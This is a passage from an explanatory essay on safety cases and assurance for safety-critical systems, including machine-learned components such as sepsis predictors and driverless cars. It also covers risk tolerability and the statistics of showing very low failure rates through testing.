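The best record available is for civil aircraft software, which Rushby cites. But its developers followed the standards DO-178B and DO-178C, mostly without an explicit safety case, so the record is better evidence for following standards than for safety cases. Rushby suggests basing new safety cases on templates that experts derive from DO-178C. This might carry over some of the standard's success, though nobody knows which parts of the process produced it.

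A reliabilist can reply that a process may be reliable before anyone has shown that it is. People knew things by sight long before they understood how eyes work. That is a fair reply, but a regulator must be able to defend her decision. Habli wrote with Alexander and Hawkins in 2020 that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. On Kaas and Habli's account, people who accept good safety cases may have knowledge, but nobody can yet show that they do.

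### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby focus on the quality of the argument itself. They introduced their approach in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), partly because they had seen existing assurance cases struggle with new challenges such as autonomous systems driven by machine learning. They developed it in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), mainly for conventional systems.

They want every step of the finished argument to be deductive, so that if the narrower claims are true, the broader one must be too. The extubation case above fails this test. All three of its claims could be true and the predictor could still be unsafe because of a hazard that nobody listed. For example, nurses might watch patients less closely because they expect the program to detect any decline. To repair the step, the developers must add a "side-claim" that the list of hazards is complete and support it, for instance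 by showing that qualified people carefully applied a recognised hazard analysis method.

The doubt is still there, but a reviewer can now examine it. The Boeing 737 MAX shows why this could matter. Boeing assumed that crews could handle an unintended activation of MCAS. That assumption depended on the side-claim that the other alarms from a faulty sensor would not distract or confuse them, and Boeing had not tested that claim.

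Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish what the evidence measures from what the developer wants to conclude. In their example, the US Army Air Force asked statisticians during the Second World War where to add armour to its aircraft. The data covered only planes that had returned, which had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. These figures seemed to favour armouring the fuselage, but Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines because planes with heavy engine damage had not come back. The reviewer's objection to the extubation tests is similar, because the records covered only patients who had reached extubation.

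To judge the strength of evidence, they ask how much better it fits the claim than the claim's denial. One measure, from the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is:

weight of evidence = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Here P(E | C) is the probability of the evidence E if the claim C is true, and P(E | not C) is its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that a predictor can pick out patients whose extubation will fail, and the evidence is that it was right about 93 per cent of test patients. In the Taiwanese study, a program that always predicted success would have scored the same. The evidence is therefore likely whether or not the claim is true. If P(E | C) is perhaps 0.9 and P(E | not C) is perhaps 0.8, the weight of the evidence is only 0.05 in base-10 logarithms.

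Suppose the developers instead show that the program gave low estimates to most patients who failed and to few who succeeded. This evidence might have a probability of 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.005 if it is false. The weight is then 2, so the evidence multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 100. These figures are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby often accept rough judgements such as "confident" or "surprised". The main benefit of this method is that assessors have to consider how the evidence would look if the claim were false.

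Developers and reviewers also search for defeaters and record each one. If a defeater holds, the developers must change the argument or the system, unless the risk is small enough to accept as a "residual doubt". Small doubts can add up, so ten warnings that a code-checking tool could not settle might be acceptable, but a hundred would not be. A separate team can write a "countercase" arguing that the system is unsafe.

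The work is complete when the conclusion is "indefeasible", which means that the developers and assessors are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. Rushby also puts this more modestly, saying that they cannot imagine any new information that would change it. A team that thinks of fewer possible problems will therefore reach this point sooner. To counter this, Rushby recommends systematic methods of analysis and several reviewers with different points of view. These help, but they cannot show that the team has thought of everything. People also have to decide how much doubt to tolerate, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that Assurance 2.0 leaves such thresholds to practitioners.

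Attempts to express confidence in a whole case as one number have gone less well. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway altered the examples given in twelve proposals and found that every proposal could produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby at first suggested multiplying the confidence in the separate claims. With twenty claims at 99 per cent each, this gives about 82 per cent, but deleting five claims and their evidence raises the figure to 86 per cent. They knew of this oddity and replied that the deletion would break the deductive argument. In August 2025 they stopped recommending the method for general use, and that December they published a replacement in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*.

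### Do the two views conflict?

Kaas and Habli regard safety arguments as informal and open to defeat, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby want deductive arguments with indefeasible conclusions and explicitly abandon the label "informal argument". These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the two pairs mostly have different standards of doubt in mind.

Kaas and Habli deny that safety claims are infallible, and so do Bloomfield and Rushby. An infallible claim is one that could not have been false. A deductive step guarantees a true conclusion only if its premises are true, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the premises of a safety case are only plausible. They call a conclusion indefeasible when people have found and dealt with the credible doubts about it, but such a conclusion can still be false. If a new sedative changed how patients breathe after extubation, all four would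 want the hospital to reopen the case.

Kaas and Habli disagree with Bloomfield and Rushby about where a safety case may contain doubt. Kaas and Habli, following Toulmin, accept steps in the argument that are only probable. Bloomfield and Rushby want to confine doubt to the evidence and assumptions, apart from residual doubts that someone has explicitly accepted. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule is more useful to a reviewer, who can reject the extubation case at once because it lacks a claim that the list of hazards is complete. But the rule does not make weak support stronger. Evidence that competent people looked carefully for hazards is only moderate evidence that they found them all, and a deductive argument that rests on it is no more certain.

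They also disagree about what justifies a belief. Kaas and Habli say it is a reliable process, while Bloomfield and Rushby say it is an argument that has survived every credible objection. Yet Rushby also needs a track record, because he wants a sound case to justify at least 90 per cent confidence that a system has no critical faults. This means that if ten systems passed the same evaluation, at most one would ever suffer a critical failure. He concedes that nobody can definitively demonstrate this.

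### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to neglect the rest. Leveson is the best-known critic of safety cases on this ground (*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, 2011). Someone asked to argue that a system is safe has a conclusion before she has the evidence, and a regulator who reads her argument may come to share her outlook. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

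One reply is that the problem is not unique to safety cases. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, asked why the people who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer badly from the same bias. A contributor to another discussion on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and had seen no systematic bias. These are personal impressions, and the 737 MAX suggests that aviation is not immune. Still, a developer working through a checklist also wants to pass.

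Hawkins accepts the criticism and proposes that developers look for objections each time they extend the argument, while they can still change the design, and that independent reviewers examine the result. Countercases are another way to find objections. A separate team seems the stronger safeguard, since developers have an interest in not finding flaws in their own work.

The most notorious safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a fire destroyed Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that it was full of errors, missed the key dangers and was essentially a paperwork exercise. He also warned that people who put "the aircraft is acceptably safe" at the top of a GSN diagram may assume what they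 are supposed to test, and he criticised consultants for producing charts that were yards long.

People have drawn opposite lessons from the loss of Nimrod XV230. The MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* presents it as an example of a culture in which employees write elaborate arguments instead of making things safe. Hawkins takes it as evidence that good safety cases matter, because Haddon-Cave concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if people had prepared its safety case with proper skill and care. That finding supports Hawkins more directly. But if defenders of a method blame every failure on poor use, no accident can count against it. A count of how often ordinary companies produce safety cases as bad as the Nimrod's would help, but there seems to be none.

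### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Habli and colleagues found little serious research on whether safety cases make systems safer. The main study, by Rinehart and colleagues for NASA in 2017, relied on published work and on interviews in which people described their own practice. They consider reports from large projects that used safety cases little more than detailed anecdotes. Some critics argue that strict standards for each industry would be a better use of the money, and safety cases also take time away from other safety work.

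Habli and colleagues reply that the same is true of most safety activities. Serious accidents are rare, companies seldom publish their safety cases, and no manager will pay to develop a system twice as an experiment. They also think there are good reasons to expect safety cases to help, even without systematic evidence. They would rather ask where and how safety cases work better than the alternatives.

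They outline a study of aircraft software that would compare an explicit safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to assess how well engineers understood the ways software failures contribute to hazards, then count software-related safety incidents over five years of operation. They suggest that a more rigorous argument might plausibly make very little difference for conventional wheel-brake software but reduce incidents for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft autonomously. Even for the taxiing software, too much formal notation might do harm by hindering communication and hiding doubts that are difficult to formalise. They admit the study would be expensive and industry might not pay for it.

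## Which parts of conventional assurance fail for a component learned from data?

Conventional assurance depends on people being able to follow a requirement from the document where somebody wrote it, through the design and the code, to a test. The aerospace industry has drawn up its own list of the places where machine learning breaks this chain. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, compared the existing aerospace standards with the way developers build learned components. The result was SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a "statement of concerns". Engineers from two helicopter makers and an avionics company, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, summarise the concerns roughly as follows:

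- The existing standards do not cover specifications that come from data, or the uncertainty that these bring.
- Engineers cannot capture requirements, trace them or set out the design in the usual way.
- Gaps in the training data can cause behaviour that nobody intended.
- The usual checks are worse at predicting and finding such behaviour.
- Designers and users may be unable to interpret what the component does.
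- The conventional parts of the system have to work with outputs that are only probably right.

The committee concluded that traditional methods cannot, on their own, give enough confidence to use machine learning in aviation.

### Examples in place of requirements

Engineers can check whether an autopilot stays within 100 feet of the selected altitude, but they cannot write an equally exact requirement for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, because nobody can say which patterns of pixels count as a pedestrian. They can require the component to detect pedestrians at 80 metres in daylight. The rest of the specification consists of thousands of pictures that people have labelled "pedestrian" or "not pedestrian". If none of those pictures shows someone in a wheelchair, the specification is incomplete, and no other document would reveal the omission.

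A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, had this kind of flaw. Patients do better if doctors treat sepsis early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of developing it. Karandeep Singh, who helped evaluate the model, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis cases from hospital billing and took the onset to be when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. But hospitals bill for sepsis differently, and clinicians miss cases. The training examples therefore specified a program that predicts when clinicians will recognise sepsis, although hospitals wanted one that would warn them earlier. Testing the model on more examples labelled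 the same way could not have exposed this mistake.

Better labels do not entirely remove the difficulty, because experts define sepsis in more than one way. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a later version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts without showing clinicians the scores. They checked the same predictions against three established definitions. One definition gave 2,366 cases of sepsis and another gave 5,832. The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition.

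### Weights that answer to no requirement

An engineer can trace a line of conventional code back to the requirement it serves, but can't do the same for a weight in a neural network, because almost every weight contributes to every output. Setting one of the 740 first-layer weights in the extubation network to zero would shift most of its predictions a little.

Some learned components are much easier to read than others, depending on their size and structure. Epic's first sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, which has roughly one weight for each fact about the patient. A reviewer with access to the model could have found the weights for facts about antibiotics and asked why a program meant to alert doctors should rely on a sign that a doctor already suspects an infection. In a network with millions of weights, the reviewer would not know which ones to check.

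### Full coverage from one test

A small example shows why structural coverage loses its meaning for a neural network. Suppose an aircraft has two altitude sensors, and the crew need a warning whenever the readings differ by more than 100 feet. A programmer might write:

- if left − right > 100, warn;
- otherwise, if right − left > 100, warn;
- otherwise, do nothing.

A test with the left sensor at 10,200 feet and the right at 10,000 produces the first warning. The coverage report shows that the second warning and the last line have not run, so the tester knows which situations she has missed.

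Now suppose a developer trains a network of two units to do the same job, using recordings in which the faulty sensor was always the left one and always read too high. Training might produce this:

unit 1 = max(0, left − right)

unit 2 = max(0, left − right − 50)

output = unit 1 + unit 2 − 150

The system warns the crew if the output is above zero. In the same test, unit 1 gives 200, unit 2 gives 150 and the output is 200, so the system warns the crew. That one test runs every line, uses every weight and activates every unit, so coverage is 100 per cent. But if the readings are the other way round, both units give zero, the output is −150 and the system gives no warning.

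Stricter coverage measures do not help. Each "max" contains a hidden decision about whether the sum is above zero, and the final step also contains a decision. A second test with equal readings reverses all three decisions, which is enough for MC/DC here. A third test with the left reading 30 feet higher activates only unit 1, so the three tests cover every combination of active and inactive units that this network allows. All three tests pass, but the network still misses half of the dangerous disagreements.

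A programmer could also have forgotten the second warning, and coverage would not have caught that either, because it measures only the code that exists. But a reviewer would notice that "right − left" never appears. She could notice the same omission in a network of two units, but not in one of two million. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that, in practice, every input exercises all the units of a neural network to some degree, so a single test case can achieve full coverage.

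### Small changes that flip the answer

With the one-line rule for altitude hold, a one-foot error in the altitude reading changes the pitch command by k, so an engineer can work out how much error the function can tolerate. Networks with many inputs can react far more sharply, because the effects of small changes to each input can add up.

Take a unit that adds up the brightness of 10,000 pixels, each between 0 and 1, with weights of +0.1 or −0.1. Brighten every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and darken the others by 0.01. A person would hardly see the difference, but the sum changes by:

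10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10

That may be enough to turn "pedestrian" into "background". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by only about 0.1. A tester who added random noise to her pictures would therefore think the unit is a hundred times steadier than it is in the worst case. An attacker can search for the worst case, which is a security problem. It is harder to say how often rain, glare or a dirty lens will come close to it.

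Ordinary programs can also jump from one answer to another. The extubation prototype's label changes at exactly 50 per cent, but somebody chose that threshold, and a tester can try 49 and 51 per cent.

### Good results that do not travel

Epic's sepsis model was already in use at hundreds of hospitals when Singh's team tested it independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The team reviewed records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had calculated a score every 15 minutes during these stays, 2,552 of which met a clinical definition of sepsis. The team ignored scores calculated after a clinician had acted.

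Epic had reported an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63. At the alert level the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67 per cent), although it raised an alert for 18 per cent of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was correct. The model identified just 183 of the patients it was supposed to help, those with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly.

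Part of the drop comes from the faulty specification rather than the move to a new hospital. Singh said that Epic's own analysis was not mistaken, since the two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently. But other tests of the same model suggest that its results varied widely from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published AUCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

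In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, a large set of decision trees that hospitals can adjust using their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. It outperformed the first version at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. The poor results from 2021 are for the first version, which more than 100 organisations were still using in August 2025.

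The sites still differed. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the hospital in Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 out of 100, while the Emory hospitals in Georgia could set it at 37. A nurse who moved from one to the other would have to relearn what a score means. Between 74 and 87 per cent of the patients flagged at these thresholds did not develop sepsis. All four health systems had already adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study can't show how it would perform at a hospital that used it without adjustment.

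### The model that runs is not quite the model that was trained

Developers train networks on powerful computers, using programming tools that are often unsuitable for aircraft. The trained network must then run on a small onboard computer, so engineers convert it and often compress it. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that these changes can introduce subtle discrepancies.

Suppose a network's weights lie between −1 and 1, and engineers compress it by storing each weight in 8 bits, which allows only 256 values. Neighbouring values are then about 0.008 apart, so rounding can move a weight by up to 0.004. In a unit with 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, the rounding errors would mostly cancel and leave an error of around 0.07, but in the worst case they would add up to nearly 4. Test results for the original network therefore do not automatically apply to the compressed one.

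Compilers also convert conventional software, from source code into machine instructions, and compilers have bugs. But a correct compiler preserves what the program does, whereas compression deliberately changes the network, and developers hope the changes will not matter.

### Why integrity levels do not transfer

Standards that use integrity levels have tables listing the development measures that each level requires. As part of the ExamAI research project, Adler and Klaes considered adding new tables for machine learning and found two obstacles (*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, 2022).

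At a given level, the new measures ought to work as well for learned components as the old ones do for ordinary software. But the new measures have no figure to match, because no standard states how well the old ones work. The failure probabilities attached to each level apply only to random hardware faults.

If engineers used the hardware figures anyway, learned components would fall well short of them. At the highest level in IEC 61508, a safety function may fail only once in every 10,000 to 100,000 times it is needed. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of trained classifiers on common tasks at between one in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers have applied many good practices. The lowest of these error rates is still at least ten times the failure rate allowed at that level.

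That comparison is a little harsh. A single misclassified picture need not cause a dangerous failure if the next one corrects it a fraction of a second later, and the lowest level allows failures as often as one time in ten. But the comparison explains why regulators have started with the lowest levels. The European aviation regulator, EASA, will at first accept no learned components at levels A or B.

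Adler and Klaes propose that developers use an assurance case to justify the measures they have chosen. This avoids relying on the tables, but assessors must then judge each argument on its merits.

### Harm without a malfunction

Integrity levels also do little to address harm that occurs when everything works as designed. A car's camera may be in perfect order and still fail to pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. Such a case falls outside the car standard ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions.

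ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", fills that gap. It covers hazards that arise because a function's design, sensors or software are not good enough for the situation, or because people misuse the function in ways the maker could have foreseen. The preliminary version that Adler and Klaes describe was meant for driver assistance, but the full 2022 standard covers all levels of driving automation. Engineers look for "triggering conditions", such as low sun or an unusual vehicle, and sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They make known hazardous situations safer by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive. They look for unknown hazardous situations through driving, simulation and search, but cannot tell how many remain.

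A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows the kind of accident that the standard addresses. At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system was travelling at about 45 miles an hour with an operator behind the wheel. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system recorded:

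| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
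| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system reported no fault in any sensor or other part. It detected the pedestrian in good time but failed to recognise that she was crossing the road. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of them apparently stationary. The designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross the road away from a marked crossing.

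When the system finally detected an emergency, it did nothing for one second, a delay Uber had added so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. By then, braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the collision, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its system was driving. The operator had been looking down, towards where she kept her phone, for most of the six seconds before the crash. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour and killed her.

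At 3.9 seconds, the car was 74 metres away. By a rough calculation, it could have stopped in a little over 40 metres, even within the system's own braking limits.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor assessment of risk as a contributing factor. Little of what went wrong depended on machine learning. Developers normally train the software that classifies objects, and its wavering is typical of a learned component. But engineers decided to discard the tracking record, to make no provision for people crossing mid-road and to delay the brakes. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing in this way, so a competent hazard analysis would probably have caught the hazard. Uber later changed all three decisions, and in its own simulation the new software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact.

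### A difference of kind or of degree?

Conventional systems have also caused harm without malfunctioning. No part of Mars Polar Lander broke, and the thrust reversers at Warsaw did what their requirements specified. Conventional systems have also failed in new settings. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because its guidance software, carried over from Ariane 4, could not handle the new rocket's higher horizontal speed. Rushby had already pointed out the missing link between integrity levels and failure rates for aircraft software.

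*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the classical safety case model fails for AI, but concedes that older safety cases already dealt with probabilistic risk, human operators and gradual drift in use. The paper treats three problems as new: developers discover some abilities only after training, there is no settled right answer to test against, and suppliers update a model without the system owner's control. Late-discovered abilities and supplier updates are mainly problems of large general-purpose models, but the lack of a settled right answer affects simple models too, as the three definitions of sepsis show.

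They also write that in classical systems the same inputs produce the same outputs, but this is equally true of a trained network whose weights stay fixed. The network's behaviour is hard to foresee because nobody wrote it down, either as a full set of requirements or as a design that people can read. This looks like a difference in kind from conventional software, and it is why tracing, code review and coverage all fail. The closest conventional case is probably a program that looks up its answers in a huge table. One test can run all of that program's code, but an engineer can still check each table entry against its source.

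The difference is smaller if one compares learned components with people or medicines. Regulators assess pilots through training, examinations, supervised practice, limits on what they may fly and regular retesting, without tracing their decisions to brain cells. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. A drug that did well in a trial may still do worse in patients who are older or sicker than the volunteers.

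*Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) sets out 20 principles drawn from the assurance of people and organisations, of software and of AI. It finds that some of the principles for people apply to AI more directly than their software equivalents. It suggests that this may help explain why organisations worry about losing accountability and effective human oversight when they bring AI into critical work. The support for this is modest, because a workshop of experienced practitioners judged whether the scheme looked sensible, but nobody has tested whether following it makes a system safer.

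Examinations for people are also of limited use as a model. An examiner who watches a pilot land well in a crosswind can infer a good deal about how she would cope with a wet runway, because examiners have long experience of which skills people usually have together. A network may label thousands of pictures correctly and then fail on a copy of one of them in which each pixel has changed by a hundredth, a kind of mistake that pilot examiners have not had to look for.

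## How safe must a system be, and can testing show that it is?

Even if engineers cannot tell what a network will do by reading it, they can run it for a long time and count its failures. Whether this is practical depends mostly on how rare the failures must be, so this section starts with the target failure rate.

### Setting a target

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained the test in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and may leave the risk as it is only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

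Suppose a railway could install a barrier that would last 25 years and prevent one death every 50 years, saving half a life on average. If the barrier costs £1 million, that is £2 million per death prevented, close to the value that British transport officials put on preventing a death, and the railway should install it. If it costs £50 million, or £100 million per death prevented, the railway can reasonably refuse. Costs between these are open to argument, because no court has said what ratio of cost to benefit counts as grossly disproportionate.

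The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, set limits around this test in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefit. Below about 1 in a million a year, the risk is "broadly acceptable", and the HSE does not usually require further action to reduce it. Between these limits, a risk is tolerable only if it is ALARP.

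Bloomfield and Rushby trace this framework to a public inquiry into nuclear safety. They describe tolerability as a social and political judgement that has to account for who bears a risk and who benefits from it. Societies do not judge risks consistently. About 40,000 people a year die on US roads, roughly 1 in 8,500 of the population. That risk exceeds the HSE's limit for the public, and few Americans would accept it from a nearby chemical plant.

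Aviation has a much stricter figure. A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as less than one in a billion per flight hour. The number comes from some rough arithmetic. When regulators chose it, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per hour

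They assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 different failures that could be catastrophic, and divided the allowance equally:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

So the target applies to each such failure, and its original purpose was to stop new aircraft from being less safe than old ones. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, would fly 375 million hours in total, so a given failure that just met the target would never occur in most such fleets.

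### Better than which driver?

The usual proposal for driverless cars is that they should be safer than human drivers. But the average human record includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a car could beat the average and still be worse than a sober, attentive driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the higher standard of being at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This seems closer to what passengers expect, but it is much harder to measure because nobody records how many miles careful drivers travel.

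The choice of which harms to measure also matters. A driverless fleet might halve total deaths while killing more cyclists. An average would hide the increase, and cyclists would have good reason to object, especially if they never chose to use the cars.

There is also a case for accepting driverless cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers, or not yet safer. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a commentary from the US research organisation, points out that early deployment could help the cars improve faster and so save more lives overall. But a backlash after a bad crash might stop the industry. The public may also want the cars to be far safer than human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby report a judgement that people are 100 times less tolerant of deaths caused by autonomous vehicles than of deaths in accidents caused by human drivers.

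### Facts and values in "safe enough"

Kaas and Habli's view that a safety claim is factual depends on separating two questions that the phrase "safe enough" combines, how safe a system is and how safe it ought to be. The cables of a lift might be a hundred times as strong as its heaviest load requires. Their strength is a fact that engineers can measure, but whether they ought to be a thousand times as strong is a value judgement. On this view, a developer who calls the lift safe enough is reporting only that it meets a threshold somebody has already set.

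The separation works well for an autopilot because regulators published the target before anyone designed the system. It works less well for the extubation predictor, which has no agreed threshold. At the Taiwanese prototype's cut-off, needless delays would have far outnumbered premature removals. A higher cut-off would prevent some premature removals but cause even more delays. Someone has to decide how much extra time on a ventilator, for how many patients, is justified to prevent one emergency. A developer who picks the cut-off and then calls the program acceptably safe has made that decision herself, perhaps without noticing.

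She can restore the separation by stating the threshold in the claim, for example "at most 3 per cent of patients with a high estimate need a new tube within 48 hours". This is a factual claim, and doctors and patients can see the 3 per cent and dispute it. But they still need a way to settle the dispute, and for most uses of AI no public body has yet provided one.

ALARP makes the value judgement even harder to separate from the assessment, because the assessor makes part of that judgement herself. She has no ready-made threshold and must decide for each measure whether its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

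No regulator in the United States has set a figure for how safe driverless cars must be, so Waymo, which runs the country's largest driverless taxi service, judges each software release against its own acceptance criteria. Its aim is "absence of unreasonable risk", and it says its published crash statistics are not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. Whether Waymo meets its criteria is a factual question, but the choice of criteria is a public question that a company with a commercial interest in the answer currently decides.

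### How much testing is enough?

Once there is a target, a short calculation shows how much testing it demands. Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of r per hour, and one failure does not make another more likely. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is:

P(no failure in n hours) = e^(−rn)

A tester who has seen no failures wants to rule out high values of r. At 95 per cent confidence, she rules out any rate that would have given a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate she cannot rule out therefore satisfies:

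e^(−rn) = 0.05

rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

r ≈ 3/n

After n hours of testing without a failure, a tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n per hour. A thousand hours without a failure therefore support a claim of no more than about three failures per thousand hours. The 95 per cent describes the method, not this particular system. A system whose true rate was exactly 3/n would still run for n hours without failing about one time in twenty.

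For altitude hold to meet aviation's target by this route, n must be:

3 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

Running day and night, one copy of the system would need about 340,000 years to complete the test, and a thousand copies would need about 340 years. A single failure during the test would invalidate the result.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to cars. Americans were then dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would have to cover:

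3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take twelve and a half years. The human record has worsened since. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of about 1.34 for 2022, which would reduce the distance to about 224 million miles.

Even driving that distance without a death shows only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. If one death occurred, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim. Measuring its death rate to within 20 per cent requires data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the public wants driverless cars to be 100 times safer than human drivers, showing that they are would take 27.5 billion miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence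 about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

These calculations are also optimistic, because they assume that test conditions match those in use, that testers notice every failure, and that the system stays the same. A million miles driven in sunny Phoenix is weak evidence of how safely a car drives in snow. After a software update, someone must show why the earlier miles still count.

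### When the target is one in a billion

Engineers have known about this problem for decades. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered ways around it in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One is to fix each fault found in testing and extrapolate from the improvement. Predicting a failure rate of one in a billion this way requires extrapolating far beyond anything the testers have observed and assuming that the trend continues.

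Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of the program. If two versions each fail on one input in 100,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail together on only one input in 10 billion. Testing each version to that level takes 300,000 inputs. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1986 by running 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would allow, because some parts of a problem are hard for everybody. To show that two particular versions fail together less than once in a billion inputs, a tester has to run them together on 3 billion inputs, and using several versions was meant to avoid that much testing.

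Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record says about the future. Suppose an assessor begins with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value as equally plausible. After n hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is:

n / (n + t)

If t equals n, the chance is one half, so a program that has run perfectly for a year has only an even chance of running without failure for another year, unless the assessor has some other reason to trust it. They examined other reasons, such as good development practice and experience with similar products, and doubted that any could justify a figure as extreme as one in a billion.

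Neither paper argues against using tests to show that a system meets a more modest target. If a reactor's shutdown system may fail once in every 10,000 times it is needed, 30,000 realistic simulated emergencies without a failure are enough, and a test team can run that many. This is one reason engineers like to divide a demanding requirement among several simpler protections.

### Adding what the assessor already believes

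An assessor usually has some idea of how safe a system is before testing begins, because she has seen the design, the hazard analysis and the record of earlier models. Bayesian statistics can combine this prior belief with test results, but the answer can depend heavily on details that nobody knows precisely, such as the probability she assigns to each possible failure rate.

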